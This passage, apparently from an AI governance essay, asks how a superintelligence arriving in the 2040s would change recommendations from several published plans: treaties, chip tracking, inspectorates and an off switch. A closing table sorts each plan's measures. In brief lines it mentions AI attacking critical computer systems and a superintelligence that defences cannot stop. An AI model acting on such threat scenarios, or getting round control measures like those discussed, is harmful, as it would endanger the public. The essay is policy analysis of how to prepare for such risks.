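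A later arrival would most clearly strengthen the case for resilience measures. MIRI's governance team objects that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. It also expects AI to be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has secured them. Fifteen more years would largely answer the objection about computer systems, because hospitals and power companies could replace most of their vulnerable software. The extra time would do less to answer the objection about weapons, and better-defended power grids wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

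### Does a date in the 2040s mean governments can wait?

Twenty years ago, a forecast of superintelligence in twenty years would have sounded alarming. Toner recalls in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that people used to argue for preparing because AI might be built "within a couple of decades", while their opponents said it wouldn't be, so preparing would be a waste of time. An official who now expects superintelligence in the 2040s could reasonably ask why any of this should start now, but that timeline is the one people used to give as a reason to prepare.

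The measures that gain most from extra time also take the longest. A treaty begun in January 2027 that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would enter into force in August 2039. If governments waited until January 2035 to begin, it would enter into force in August 2047, too late if superintelligence arrived in 2045. Research fields grow slowly too. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

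A government is also unlikely to be as confident about a late date as this comparison assumes. If its median estimate is the start of 2045 and the chance of arrival is the same every year, superintelligence still has a 21% chance of arriving before 2033. That chance justifies keeping some emergency measures ready.

The official is right that some things should wait, such as setting detailed limits for 2042, because inspectors don't yet know what chips or training methods they will face then. They can still begin to train staff, count chips and agree on how to share information.

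The table applies these judgments to each plan that makes recommendations.

| Plan | Unchanged | Weakened | Strengthened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Ordinary laboratory security | Government project by 2028; extreme security | – | Preference for natural gas |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Chip tracking; protection for whistleblowers | A deal in 2029 | A treaty with China on a slower schedule | – |
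| Anthropic | Compulsory testing and audits | 50 GW by 2027; most chip controls | Disease surveillance; hardened infrastructure | Perhaps the ban on chip sales to China |
| OpenAI | Public reporting on self-improvement | Data-center spending that assumes early success | International inspectorate | – |
| MIRI | Preparing an Off Switch | An immediate halt; a fixed compute cap | The staged route to a treaty; research restrictions, if a cap has to last | – |
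| *A Narrow Path* | – | Immediate national bans | Inspectorate; joint laboratory; research on measuring intelligence | – |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Compute accounting | A pause at the president's request; immediate caps | Strict liability; tiered safety rules; controls built into chips | – |
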